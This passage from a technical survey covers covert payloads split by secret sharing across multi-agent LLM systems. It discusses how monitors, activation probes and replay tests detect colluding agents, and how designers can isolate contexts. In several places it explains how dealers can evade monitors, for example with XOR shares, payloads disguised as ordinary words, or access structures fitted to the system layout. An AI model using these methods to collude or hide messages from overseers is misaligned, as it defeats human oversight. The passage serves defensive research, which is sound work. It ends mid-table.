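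An inspector who knows the decoding rule may still be unable to tell whether the messages hide a payload. In the example modulo 11, the shares 10 and 2 yield the payload 7, but so would the digits 10 and 2 from two honest agents, because every pair of digits yields something. The rule helps when the inspector can recognise the result, as with a readable program. A random key is not recognisable by itself, but an operator who knows which keys are worth stealing could compare the result with those, and a match on 128 bits would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

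If the payload is less than fully random, the shares do depend on each other. For the two shares at x = 1 and x = 2 in the example modulo 11,

I(X₁; X₂) = log₂ 11 − H(S)

This follows because each share alone is uniform, while the pair's entropy is the payload's entropy plus that of the random slope. If the payload is uniformly random, the right-hand side is zero. With only two equally likely payloads, the visible dependence is about 2.46 bits. If the dealer keeps sending the payload 7 with fresh slopes, then twice the first share minus the second always equals 7. Only 11 of the 121 possible pairs occur, and an ordinary test for independence would detect this after enough rounds.

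Spare shares give the inspector a check that works whatever the payload is. Any three points of a 2-of-3 scheme lie on one line, so the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 must satisfy

y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = 0 (modulo 11)

The shares 10, 2 and 5 pass, since 10 − 4 + 5 = 11. Three unrelated digits pass one time in eleven, and would pass eight rounds in a row about once in 214 million attempts. With shares as long as a 128-bit key, a single set of three would be conclusive. The inspector doesn't have to recognise the payload to run this test. This is the kind of redundancy Rauh describes, since any two shares look independent and the relation appears only when the third is included.

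Schemes without straight lines have the same weakness. Rauh gives a 2-of-3 scheme for a one-bit secret in which each participant holds two bits. Any two participants can compute the secret, so an inspector with all three shares can compute it from each of the three pairs and check whether the answers agree. With six unrelated bits, the three answers would agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on twenty secrets in a row would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

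In general, n shares with threshold t satisfy n − t independent checks, so the spare shares that protect a dealer against losses also give an inspector more checks to test. To use them, the inspector must pool at least t + 1 shares, extract their exact values from the covers and suspect the right kind of relation, so a monitor that reads one message at a time gains nothing from the redundancy.

### Reading one message at a time

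Real inspectors read covers, and a cover can betray a share whose value reveals nothing. Hu and Wang prove a limit on this kind of detection in terms of *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For any detector that sees a single fragment,

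detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance between attack and benign fragments

If the distance is 0.02 and the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of innocent messages, no detector can catch more than 3% of the fragments. A better classifier cannot raise this limit, which depends only on the fragments.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is the largest test so far of how much an inspector can learn from current fragments. It re-implements the Collaborative Shadows attack with four encrypted slices and records 2,082 runs with five open-weight models, averaging 14 steps. The agents queried a database in one tool environment and called weather, news and geography services in the other. Of these runs, 1,101 contained no slice, and the attack succeeded in 428 of the other 981.

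The researchers trained a classifier on simple statistics of the tool outputs, such as how random the characters look, and applied it to each run as it unfolded. With a threshold set for about 1% false alarms on runs without slices, it flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. It almost never fired before the first slice appeared. The attacker's program assembles the slices only after the run, so an operator who controls what happens next could stop the attack.

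The actual false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without slices but 27.6% across all safe runs, including failed attacks. These rates imply that the classifier flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. Many operators would want those alarms, so the 1.1% is the better guide to nuisance alarms in ordinary use. A more cautious detector, trained only on complete runs, had false alarms on 2.5% of all safe runs, but it caught 86.0% of the successful attacks and left a median of only three steps.

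Little of this success comes from combining evidence across steps. A detector given only the current tool output, with no memory of earlier steps, caught between 93.7% and 100% of the successful attacks at the same false-alarm setting. A block of encrypted text makes a tool output longer and more random-looking, so one slice is enough to raise the alarm. The detector picks up that something is being planted without revealing what it is, so this result is consistent with the secrecy of a share.

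To find out how much depended on these surface cues, the researchers rewrote the recorded slices as ordinary English words. The detection rates at about 1% false alarms then fell:

| What the detector saw | Encrypted text | Words, with length as a cue | Words, without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run so far | 99.3–99.5% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| The current output only | 93.7–100% | 77.8% | 30.4% |

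Earlier steps helped the detector only when length was unavailable. In that case, the detector that read the whole run did better for all five models in the database environment but worse for four of the five in the other environment.

Detectors also transferred badly between environments. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of attacks caught with the proportion of alarms that were correct. For a detector trained on the weather, news and geography tools and tested on the database, removing the length features cut F1 from 0.829 to 0.026. When the training and test environments were swapped, removing them cut F1 only from 0.690 to 0.663.

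A low F1 can exaggerate the failure. In a comparable transfer test with encrypted text, F1 was 0.000, but the detector still tended to score attacks higher than safe runs. The alarm threshold was wrong for the new environment, so recalibrating it might recover part of the loss. A language model fine-tuned on the raw text kept a usable threshold in the harder direction, but did worse in the easier direction once the slices looked like ordinary words.

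Length differences can also make evaluations misleading. On R-Judge, a public benchmark of agent safety, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only length features reached an *AUROC* of 0.940. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random innocent run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacks had the same lengths as the innocent runs, the classifier did no better than chance.

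General-purpose safety monitors did no better in the *Early Detection* experiments. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. Two language models prompted to judge the runs also failed to separate attacks from safe runs. The agents reasoned normally at every step, so the monitors had no unusual behaviour to detect.

### Pooling messages without knowing how they combine

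Giving the monitor every message removes the limit on single fragments, but Hu and Wang show how little this can achieve by itself. In one test, they ran an attack 50 times on a model that completed it every time without a defence. Each fragment resembled ordinary traffic. They set every monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent runs:

| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
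| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, not decoded | 0 |
| All fragments and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
| All fragments and a language model guessing how they fit together | 6 |
| The full trace, read by a trained prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| All fragments, decoded with the right family of encodings | 50 |

The last monitor had information that a real defender would usually lack, and Hu and Wang treat its performance as an upper limit. For their program fragments, they also built a monitor that needed neither the encoding nor examples of attacks. It learned what assembled outputs normally look like and flagged those with the structure of code. Its mean AUROC across unseen encodings was 0.874.

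That monitor depended heavily on innocent traffic containing no code. When the innocent runs included real programming work, its AUROC dropped to 0.090, meaning it usually ranked innocent code as more suspicious than the attack. On a harmful instruction written in plain language, its AUROC was 0.406. So the approach works when the finished payload has a form that ordinary traffic lacks, and a payload that looks random has no such form, even after correct decoding.

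To pool messages, an inspector also has to know which ones belong together. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) summarises experiments in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model. Monitors that checked one instance at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which instances to consider together. With 20 messages and a threshold of three, there are 1,140 sets of three to examine.

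Pooling messages is more effective when each one has a weak trace of the same kind, because the evidence then accumulates without decoding. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured both this effect and its limits in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. In their study, a sender reads an incident record and writes a short message, which a receiver uses to choose one of 16 routes. The record also contains a private bit unrelated to routing.

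Their theoretical example compares two senders that always name the right route and add one extra bit. The honest sender picks the extra bit by coin flip and leaks nothing, while the dishonest one copies the private bit and leaks all of it. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the messages and the receiver's actions have exactly the same distribution in both cases. Even with unlimited data, an auditor couldn't tell the senders apart without a trusted record of the private bit behind each message. Similarly, a reader with one XOR share needs the other share to see the connection.

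In the experiment, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, acted as a compromised sender whose choice of message depended on the private bit. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The sender named the right route 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for the honest version. Monitors based on the messages' structure, their characters or how surprising the text was had an AUROC of about 0.5, about what random guessing would give.

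A monitor that knew how the sender chose its messages scored 0.645 on single messages, close to the theoretical ceiling of 0.671, and 0.972 on groups of 16. The sender was detectable largely because 18.8% of the honest model's messages mentioned an administrative detail it had been instructed to omit. The same monitor scored only 0.540 on groups of 16 from a second sender, which was built to preserve the honest distribution, although a decoder still recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds. A control monitor that knew the code and received the true private bits detected both senders perfectly over 16 messages.

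Pandey and colleagues also consider a sender and receiver who share a fresh random bit for every message. In their balanced case, even an auditor who knows the private bit behind each message finds no change. This is the XOR scheme again, with the message and the shared random bit acting as two shares of the private bit. The auditor has only one of these shares.

Restricting the message worked better than inspecting it. When the researchers replaced each message with a fixed phrase for its route, all of the receiver's decisions stayed the same, but the decoder's success fell from 100% to 49.95%, about what guessing would achieve. They prove that the remaining information is at most twice the rate of routing errors, or about 0.028 bits here, even if the sender and receiver share a key. This protection works only for tasks that don't need free text.

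### Testing what a message does

In Pandey and colleagues' model, the receiver is a known program, so its actions give the auditor no information beyond the messages. If the receiver is instead an agent that may secretly act on a payload, its behaviour is evidence of what it has understood. In a *test of effect*, the auditor changes a message and checks whether the agent reading it then acts differently.

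*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares the suspected partner with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that sees the partner's role and the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. The test rewords a logged message without changing its meaning and replays the prompt to both. If the partner's choices change and the outsider's don't, the partner was probably responding to something hidden in the wording. The score is the total variation distance for the partner minus that for the outsider, corrected for random variation in their replies.

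The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each of the five conditions had 10 markets and 40 replayed turns:

| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider |
|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 |
| Shared bonus and a hidden code | 0.59 |
| Hidden code plus a stated intention | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted |

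The 95% intervals were above 0.29 in every condition with a code and no higher than 0.10 in every condition without one. Monitors that only read messages did poorly. One that read only the suspected speaker's messages classified all 50 markets as "no collusion", and one that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the 10 honest markets as collusive.

The test cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning, since rewording preserves the meaning. The evidence also comes from a single market game, in which the code was given by instruction, the speaker was scripted and the colluders didn't know about the test. It shows that an inspector can catch a partner obeying such a code, but not how well the test would work on codes that agents develop themselves.

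Each message in this market carried the whole hidden instruction. Split payloads complicate the test, because the effect of one share depends on which others the reader has. Suppose a reader acts only after rebuilding a payload from two XOR shares. Replaying either message alone has no effect, so the inspector has to leave the rest of the reader's context in place. Removing either share from that full context changes the reader's behaviour.

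Removing one message at a time doesn't reveal a payload that has spare shares. Suppose a reader receives 20 messages, five of which carry shares of a 3-of-5 payload. Removing any one message leaves at least four shares, so the reader still rebuilds the payload. Each message therefore appears to have no effect, although the five together determine what the reader does. Removing pairs doesn't help either, because at least three shares remain. The inspector sees an effect only after removing n − t + 1 = 3 shares together, and only 10 of the 1,140 possible sets of three messages consist entirely of shares.

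Larger random removals are much more efficient. If the inspector deletes each message with probability one half, at least three of the five shares disappear half the time. A handful of replays would probably show an effect, but not which messages caused it. Deleting half of a reader's messages will also disrupt honest work, so the inspector would need a comparison such as Denamganaï's outsider to judge how much disruption is normal. This combination follows from the threshold model, but none of the experiments described here tried it.

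Rewording a message can reveal a share that removing the message would miss, because a reader who uses the altered share without checking it gets the wrong payload. A reader who checks all five shares can correct a single error, so an inspector would need to reword several messages at once against such a reader.

An inspector cannot replay prompts when another organisation runs the agents. For that case, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes comparing outputs with outcomes over many runs. The detector estimates the mutual information between what an agent writes and, for example, who wins an auction. It also shuffles the agents' identities to check whether the connection depends on who wrote what, and sets its alarm threshold using runs known to be free of collusion. The paper labels its results as placeholders, so the design has no measured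 performance yet.

A detector of this kind would have to look at groups of agents. Suppose two agents split a bit by XOR and an outcome follows that bit. Each share alone has zero mutual information with the outcome, but the two together determine it. The inspector uses the outcome because it doesn't have the payload. The XOR of two unrelated random bits would match the outcome in 20 consecutive runs only about once in a million attempts, so the inspector could detect short shares quite quickly. With long shares, which almost never repeat, the inspector would have to guess the combining rule first.

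Any test of whether a hidden message has an effect must include whatever reads that message. In Collaborative Shadows, the reader is a program outside the agents, so replaying the agents' prompts without a slice would show little or no change, even in a successful attack.

### Reading the agents' internal states

An operator who runs the models can also inspect their *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it writes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Two published detectors that use this method had strong reported results at identifying colluding agents. Mohsin and Rahman point out that in both evaluations every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

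A dataset of 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews was built to separate receiving an instruction to collude from deciding to follow it. Each committee had three to eight members, who debated for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received the collusion instruction and a note that they had decided to refuse. The probe from NARCBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A re-implementation of the other detector, AcMAS, flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

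Training a probe with refusers as innocent examples raised its AUROC to 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers then removed the instruction from the agents' contexts, so the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction and the refusal note.

The timing of the measurement also mattered. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' preferred option scored 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it. Reading the public debate helped little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for that option before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

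The activations contain some evidence of the decision itself. In another test, all the agents received the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude. Even without the instruction in view, a probe trained on these choices distinguished those who joined from those who refused with an AUROC of 0.73. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts. The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some models' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995.

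In all these experiments, the agents have a goal or an instruction to collude. An agent that unknowingly carries a share, like the sub-agents in Collaborative Shadows, has neither, so it makes no decision to collude that a probe could be trained to detect.

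## How do access structures tell a designer which readers to limit?

A designer can control who collects messages without being able to recognise a share. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents with the same one-time pad, a secret random string used only once, could hide information in text undetectably, and that monitoring communications alone cannot solve this problem. To decide which readers to limit, a designer must know which combinations of shares would rebuild a payload and which combinations each reader can gather.

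### Authorised and forbidden sets

*Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, 1993) defines a scheme's access structure as the family of all groups of holders who can reconstruct the secret. In a threshold scheme, this family consists of all groups of t or more. Since one agent can hold several shares, the sets here are of shares rather than agents. A set in the access structure is *authorised*, and any other set is *forbidden*.

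Access structures are *monotone*, which means that adding a share to an authorised set leaves it authorised. A reader who can rebuild the payload from two shares can still do so after receiving a third, by ignoring the extra share. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, find it hard to imagine a meaningful scheme without this property. A language model might lose track of two shares among hundreds of pages of other text, but a designer shouldn't rely on that.

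Because an access structure is monotone, a list of its *minimal authorised sets* is enough to determine all the other authorised sets. A minimal authorised set can no longer recover the secret if it loses any share. *Linear Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-uniform access structures* (2021) calls this list the basis. The largest forbidden sets, which become authorised if they gain any further share, also determine the structure.

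Benaloh and Leichter's main example has four shares, A, B, C and D. A reader can rebuild the secret from A and B together or from C and D together. Those two pairs are the minimal authorised sets. The largest forbidden sets are the other four pairs: A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D.

To keep the secret from a reader, a designer must withhold at least one share from every minimal authorised set. For a threshold scheme, this gives the earlier rule of withholding any n − t + 1 shares. In the example with two pairs, withholding A and C works, but withholding A and B fails because the reader can still recover the secret from C and D.

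No threshold scheme can produce this structure, even if some holders get more shares than others. Benaloh and Leichter prove this by contradiction. If the threshold is t, A and B must together hold at least t shares, and so must C and D. At least one holder in each pair then has t/2 or more shares. Those two holders together have at least t shares, so they can recover the secret, even though the structure forbids mixed pairs from doing so.

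Four shares allow 166 access structures, excluding the trivial cases where no set of shares is enough or a reader needs no shares. Only four of the 166 are plain thresholds over all the shares.

### What a complicated structure costs the dealer

Ito and colleagues first showed in 1987 that a dealer can realise every monotone access structure. Their method gives each holder several shares of an ordinary threshold scheme. Benaloh and Leichter found a simpler method that follows the structure's formula. The dealer passes the same value to both branches of an "or", and splits the value at an "and" into random parts that add up to it.

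To share the payload 7 modulo 11 so that either A and B or C and D can rebuild it, the dealer splits 7 twice. The dealer first draws 4 at random for A and gives B the remainder, 3, then draws 6 at random for C and gives D the remainder, 1. A reader with the shares of A and C holds 4 and 6, two random digits independent of the payload. Each share is a single digit, so the shares take no more space than in a threshold scheme.

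Benaloh and Leichter prove that if B and C together can also recover the payload, at least one holder's share must come from a larger range of values than the payload does. Splitting the payload separately for each of the three pairs works, but B and C must then hold two values each.

*Secret Sharing for General Access Structures* (Applebaum, 2020) gives two methods. The first splits the payload separately for each minimal authorised set, as in the example. The second makes one random piece for each largest forbidden set and gives it to everyone outside that set. The pieces add up to the payload, and every forbidden group lacks at least one. In the worst case, the total data the holders store under either method grows like 2ⁿ for n holders.

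Suppose a dealer used the first recipe to let any five of ten agents recover a 128-bit key. There are 252 groups of five, and each agent belongs to 126 of them, so every agent would have to hide 16,128 bits. Shamir's scheme needs only 128 bits per agent because one polynomial serves all the groups. Shares must be slightly longer than the secret when it is very short. *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023) cites a proof that a one-bit secret needs shares of log₂(t + 1) bits whenever t is less than n. For a 2-of-3 scheme that is about 1.58 bits, which explains why the participants in Rauh's example hold two bits each.

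Cryptographers don't know how large shares must be for the hardest access structures. Beimel (2011), in *Secret-sharing schemes*, conjectures that they must grow exponentially with the number of parties, n. *Lower Bounds for Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-Hypergraphs* (Beimel, 2023) reports that, after about 30 years without substantial improvement on 2ⁿ, the best general scheme had shares just under 2^(0.585n) times the secret's size. The best proven lower bound on the total share size was far smaller, on the order of n²/log n times the secret's size.

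In *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, Williamson (2026) claims to raise that lower bound to the order of n². For his structure with nine participants, the shares must total at least 15 times the secret's length, compared with about nine times for a threshold scheme with a long secret. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who built the main argument with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and then checked the proof line by line.

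The room that shares take up doesn't protect a designer much. A dealer with little room in the covers may have to avoid an elaborate structure, but can still use XOR if the aim is only for one reader to combine two particular messages. Small authorised sets like this need the least room, and they are also the hardest for the designer to keep away from readers.

### Computing what each reader can collect

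The dealer chooses the access structure, and the designer chooses each reader's exposure set. By definition, the design succeeds if no untrusted reader's exposure set contains an authorised set. Under a threshold scheme, this means every untrusted reader gets fewer than t distinct shares. If two untrusted readers can exchange what they read outside the system, the designer has to check the union of their exposure sets.

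A graph of who reads whom gives the exposure sets. *Illusion* (2026), a paper on keeping the layout of agent systems confidential, represents each agent as a point and draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second can receive the first's messages. A share can follow the arrows through any number of relays. A reader's exposure set therefore contains the shares it wrote itself and those of every agent from which a path leads to it. In symbols, if the agents u₁, …, uₖ send messages directly to v,

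E(v) = own shares of v ∪ E(u₁) ∪ … ∪ E(uₖ)

This rule holds however cleverly the relays recode what they receive. Let S be the payload and C everything in the reader's context. If knowledge of the payload enters the system only through the shares, then

I(S; C) ≤ I(S; shares in the reader's exposure set)

because processing a message cannot add information about S that the message lacked. When the exposure set is forbidden and the scheme is perfect, the right-hand side is zero. The rule can exaggerate the danger, since a relay may lose or garble a share, but it never misses a path that is in the graph.

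In a pipeline with one shared context, such as the one in *PRISM*, every agent reads the output of all the agents before it. If each agent contributes one share, the first agent holds one share, the second holds two, and so on. With a threshold of three, the third agent and all later ones can rebuild the payload. Passing each report only to the next agent doesn't change the exposure sets, because the next agent can repeat what it read.

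The graph in *Illusion* has no loops, but orchestrators usually both send instructions and receive reports. If a designer draws the orchestrator as a single point, it appears to connect every worker with every other. Drawing a separate point for each turn is more accurate, because the arrows then only run forward in time. If the orchestrator writes all the instructions before it reads any report, no worker receives another worker's share. If it reads the first reports and then assigns a second round of tasks, each worker in that round may receive everything from the first. A designer can remove those paths by having one agent plan the work and another read the results, provided that the planner never sees the results.

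The graph must include every reader, such as people and programs that collect logs, and every route, such as files that one agent writes and another opens. A graph of the agents alone would have missed the reader in Collaborative Shadows.

To be safe, a designer should count the shares that could fit in everything a reader has received. This count can exceed the number of senders, because one sender can supply several shares, in separate reports or in a single long one. A reader that remembers earlier runs can also combine shares from those runs with new ones. The count equals the number of senders only if each sends one message with room for one share.

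Researchers have only recently begun to measure how a system's network structure affects leaks. *Topology Matters* (2025) introduced a framework for this and criticised earlier studies of data theft for not controlling where agents are in the network or how far apart they are.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested whether combining two agents' views would reveal a private value that neither agent had alone. It found no confirmed case among 172,949 pairs across six network settings. Initial screening flagged 503 pairs, but an audit found no evidence of the true value in 443 of them, and in the other 60 one agent already had the complete value. The test looked for accidental reconstruction, so the result is consistent with the earlier proof that agents don't produce shares without a common source, but it gives little reassurance about a dealer who splits a value deliberately. The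 paper also found that a value an agent states openly does spread, which is the simplest case of the reachability rule.

### Four workers, an orchestrator and a writer

Suppose four workers each research part of a question and send one report to an orchestrator. The orchestrator condenses the reports into a digest, and a writer turns the digest into the final answer. Each report carries one share of a payload with a threshold of three.

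Each worker's exposure set contains only its own share, while the orchestrator's contains all four. The writer reads a single document, but a path leads to it from every worker, so its exposure set also contains all four shares. Both agents are therefore over the threshold. The writer would have trouble rebuilding the payload if an honest orchestrator had reworded the reports, but a compromised orchestrator could rebuild the payload itself and hide all of it in the digest.

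The designer now replaces the orchestrator with two sub-orchestrators. The left one reads workers 1 and 2, and the right one reads workers 3 and 4. Each then has two of the three shares needed to rebuild the payload. This holds only if the sub-orchestrators carry no shares themselves and each worker reports only once. If a poisoned tool gave the left sub-orchestrator a fifth share from the same polynomial, it would have three and could rebuild the payload.

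The two digests still have to become one answer, and whatever merges them can receive all four shares. The merge stays exposed under every access structure that the four workers' shares can satisfy, while the sub-orchestrators are safe only under some of them:

| Shares that suffice | Left (1 and 2) | Right (3 and 4) | Final merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | cannot rebuild | cannot rebuild | can rebuild |
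| Any three | cannot rebuild | cannot rebuild | can rebuild |
| Any two | can rebuild | can rebuild | can rebuild |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | can rebuild | can rebuild | can rebuild |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | cannot rebuild | cannot rebuild | can rebuild |
| 1 and any other | can rebuild | cannot rebuild | can rebuild |

Adding more layers only moves the merge further along. If the answer draws on all four workers, a path leads from each of them to the answer, so some point in the graph has all four shares in its exposure set. Anyone who reads the answer is downstream of that point. A designer can choose what sits at the merge and how much gets through it, but cannot remove it without giving up an answer that uses all four workers' output.

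The merge can be an ordinary, trusted program that combines reports by fixed rules, so it won't follow a hidden instruction or search for shares. But if it pastes the digests together and sends them to the writer, the writer can still collect all four shares. The program protects later readers only if it discards most of what it receives, for example by copying four agreed figures into a table and dropping the surrounding text. Even the figures can carry hidden information if the workers can choose their last digits.

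Alternatively, a designer can limit what the sub-orchestrators send so tightly that the merge doesn't need to be trusted. Suppose each may send only one of eight fixed verdicts. A verdict carries at most three bits, so the two sub-orchestrators together can give the merge at most six bits about the payload, whatever the workers hid in their reports. This works for tasks such as approving a loan or routing a complaint, but not for a long written analysis, which requires someone to read free text from all the workers.

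For a written analysis, a designer can still limit what the merging agent can do. An agent with no tools and no lasting memory, whose only output is a draft for a person, can rebuild a payload but can't run it or email it to anyone. This helps against a payload meant for an agent to act on, but not against one meant for whoever receives the finished report.

A monitor that pools messages raises the same problem as the merging agent, because it receives every share. If the monitor is a language model that can send free text to other agents, it adds a path from every worker to each of those agents. A monitor that can only raise an alarm or stay silent reveals at most one bit per run to the agents it watches.

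### When the designer doesn't know the structure

All these checks require knowing the access structure, which a covert dealer won't reveal. Textbook schemes make it public, but *Access Structure Hiding Secret Sharing from Novel Set Systems and Vector Families* (2020) develops schemes that conceal it until an authorised group collaborates. A dealer among agents may not need such a scheme, since it could disclose the structure only to the reader. The shares don't reveal the structure either, because a share in Shamir's scheme has the same length whether the threshold is two or five, unless the payload is very short.

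The designer needs only a lower limit, m, on the number of shares in any authorised set, not the exact access structure. Any reader with m − 1 or fewer shares learns nothing, whether or not the structure is a threshold. Guessing m too low restricts collaboration more than necessary, while guessing too high may let a reader rebuild the payload.

The cautious choice is m = 2, which covers every split in which no single share reveals the payload. An untrusted reader may then receive only one share. A worker that has written a share may not read another worker's free text, because it would then have two shares. It couldn't review code or answer arguments from other workers, and no untrusted agent could summarise two reports. This leaves separate workers that all report to trusted programs or through narrow exits.

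With 12 workers that each send one share, and sub-orchestrators that carry none, the assumed minimum determines how much untrusted agents can combine:

| Assumed smallest authorised set | Workers per sub-orchestrator | Sub-orchestrators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |

A designer can't rely on a dealer choosing a high threshold, even though the known attacks required every fragment, because a dealer who knows the layout can fit the structure to it. If the intended reader receives messages from workers 3 and 8, the dealer can split the payload by XOR between those two and leave the other ten out. In the same way, a dealer can defeat any design that lets an untrusted reader collect two or more shares, however small a fraction of the traffic they are.

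Hiding the layout makes this harder. *Illusion* argues that revealing who talks to whom lets attackers target critical agents, and it studies how an outsider could infer the layout from what a system reveals. But an orchestrator that acts as the dealer already knows the layout, so hiding it helps mainly against outsiders.

The designer can also assign workers to sub-orchestrators at random after the dealer has made the shares. Four workers can be split into two pairs in three ways. If recovering the payload takes the shares of workers 1 and 2, or of workers 3 and 4, random pairing gives the sub-orchestrators an authorised set one time in three. The dealer can respond by making any two shares sufficient, so that every pairing works. This takes no more room per share if the payload is long enough, but it weakens secrecy, because any inspector who obtains two shares and knows the decoding rule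 can also read the payload. Random assignment therefore makes the dealer's task harder but doesn't guarantee that the payload is blocked.

A limit based on counting shares can also be far too strict. Beimel points out that forbidden sets can be much larger than minimal authorised ones. Suppose one agent carries a random key and nine others each carry the same payload, masked with that key. Any reader with the key and one masked copy can recover the payload, but a reader with all nine copies and no key learns nothing about it. A designer who knew which agent had the key could withhold that share and let everyone read the rest. Without that knowledge, the designer has to treat every pair of shares as dangerous.

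### What a designer can still guarantee

Some payloads have an access structure that the designer can write down. In the earlier example of the three employees with an illness, the sensitive combination is the sick-leave report and the staff directory. A personnel department can identify this combination without guessing at a dealer's plans, so it can let many agents read the directory and several others read the report, as long as no untrusted agent can get both. This permits far more collaboration than a limit of one document per agent, though enforcing it may require tracking what each reader has already seen. The rule covers only the combinations that the designer knows about, and it does not protect against shares that a dealer has hidden in either document.

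A reader that no share can reach is safe under every access structure, even an unknown one. Few useful agents can work without input from others, but a designer can reserve this protection for those with the most dangerous tools. To find them, the designer follows the arrows backwards from an action such as a bank transfer and lists every agent whose text could influence it. Suppose the agent that makes the transfer receives only an amount and an account from a trusted program, which checks both against an approved invoice. Most of the system can then exchange text freely without giving a rebuilt payload control over the money.

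The capacity of each message can also set a minimum number of messages a reader needs. If a message can carry at most c hidden bits and the payload contains L bits of uncertainty, an authorised set must contain at least L/c messages. For example, if the format limits every message to 20 hidden bits, no scheme can deliver a 128-bit key in fewer than seven messages. The designer can rely on this limit without knowing the threshold.

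The limit prevents complete recovery but still allows partial leaks. A dealer who cuts the key into slices could get 120 of its 128 bits to a reader in six messages. Only 256 candidates would remain, and a short program could try them all. Two messages would reveal at most 40 bits and leave at least 2⁸⁸ equally likely keys, so the designer should set the allowance well below seven. The calculation holds only if the message format is enforced, because a paragraph of free text can hide far more than 20 bits. The limit also doesn't protect against a payload as short as "start now", which two agents can send in a single bit if they have already agreed what that bit means.

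## How is context isolation built, and what does it guarantee?

*Context isolation* means that each agent's context holds only what that agent is allowed to see. A model can't isolate its own context, because by the time it reads an instruction to ignore some text, that text is already there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. It relies for enforcement on a *reference monitor*, which is ordinary code that checks every request against a written policy and that the model cannot bypass.

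Researchers designed most of the systems below to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other data that an agent will read. They tested these systems against planted instructions or attempts to extract private data, not split payloads, so the effect on shares has to be inferred from how the systems work.

### Separate contexts

The simplest arrangement gives each agent its own context and passes only selected items between agents. *IsolateGPT* (2024) proposes an architecture of this kind for language-model agents. It cites site isolation in web browsers, which runs different websites in separate processes so that one site cannot read another's data.

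*AirGapAgent* (2024) protects a user's data from an outsider who talks to the user's assistant. A component called the minimizer selects the data that the task requires, and the agent in the conversation receives only that selection. The outsider may still hijack the conversation, but the agent cannot reveal the data that the minimizer withheld. In tests on synthetic user profiles and tasks, the design scored about 90% on both usefulness and privacy. It also withstood hijacking attacks that cut a baseline agent's privacy score by about 50%. A language model decided which data counted as private in these tests, so the scores may not reflect what real users would want to keep private.

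Selecting context by relevance doesn't keep out shares. If a share is hidden in a document that the task needs, a minimizer that correctly selects the document also passes on the share.

### Labels carried through the agent loop

*Information-flow control* labels each piece of data and checks the label whenever the data moves. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provides the mathematics. Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, and any two have a *join*, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Text made from a public and a confidential document is labelled "confidential", the join of their two labels, and may go only where confidential data may go.

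Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to a single agent in a system called Fides. One label records who may read a piece of data, and another records whether its source is trusted. The agent's loop then works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the context's, the code stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
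3. The model requests the next tool call and can use variable names as arguments. The code fills in the contents.
4. Before the call runs, the code checks its labels against the policy.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails and wants it sent to a colleague. The emails are stored in a variable, and their text never enters the planning model's context. The planning model passes the variable to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and the resulting summary is stored in a second variable. The planning model then issues a command to send the second variable's contents to the colleague. If its choice of action depends on something in the emails, it can query the quarantined model for a yes or no and inspect only that answer.

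Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. They paired every task with every attacker goal from the same environment and removed successes that the benchmark had misjudged. The task figures below are unweighted averages over the four environments:

| Planner | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, with policy | Tasks done without attacks, no policy | Tasks done without attacks, with policy |
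|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
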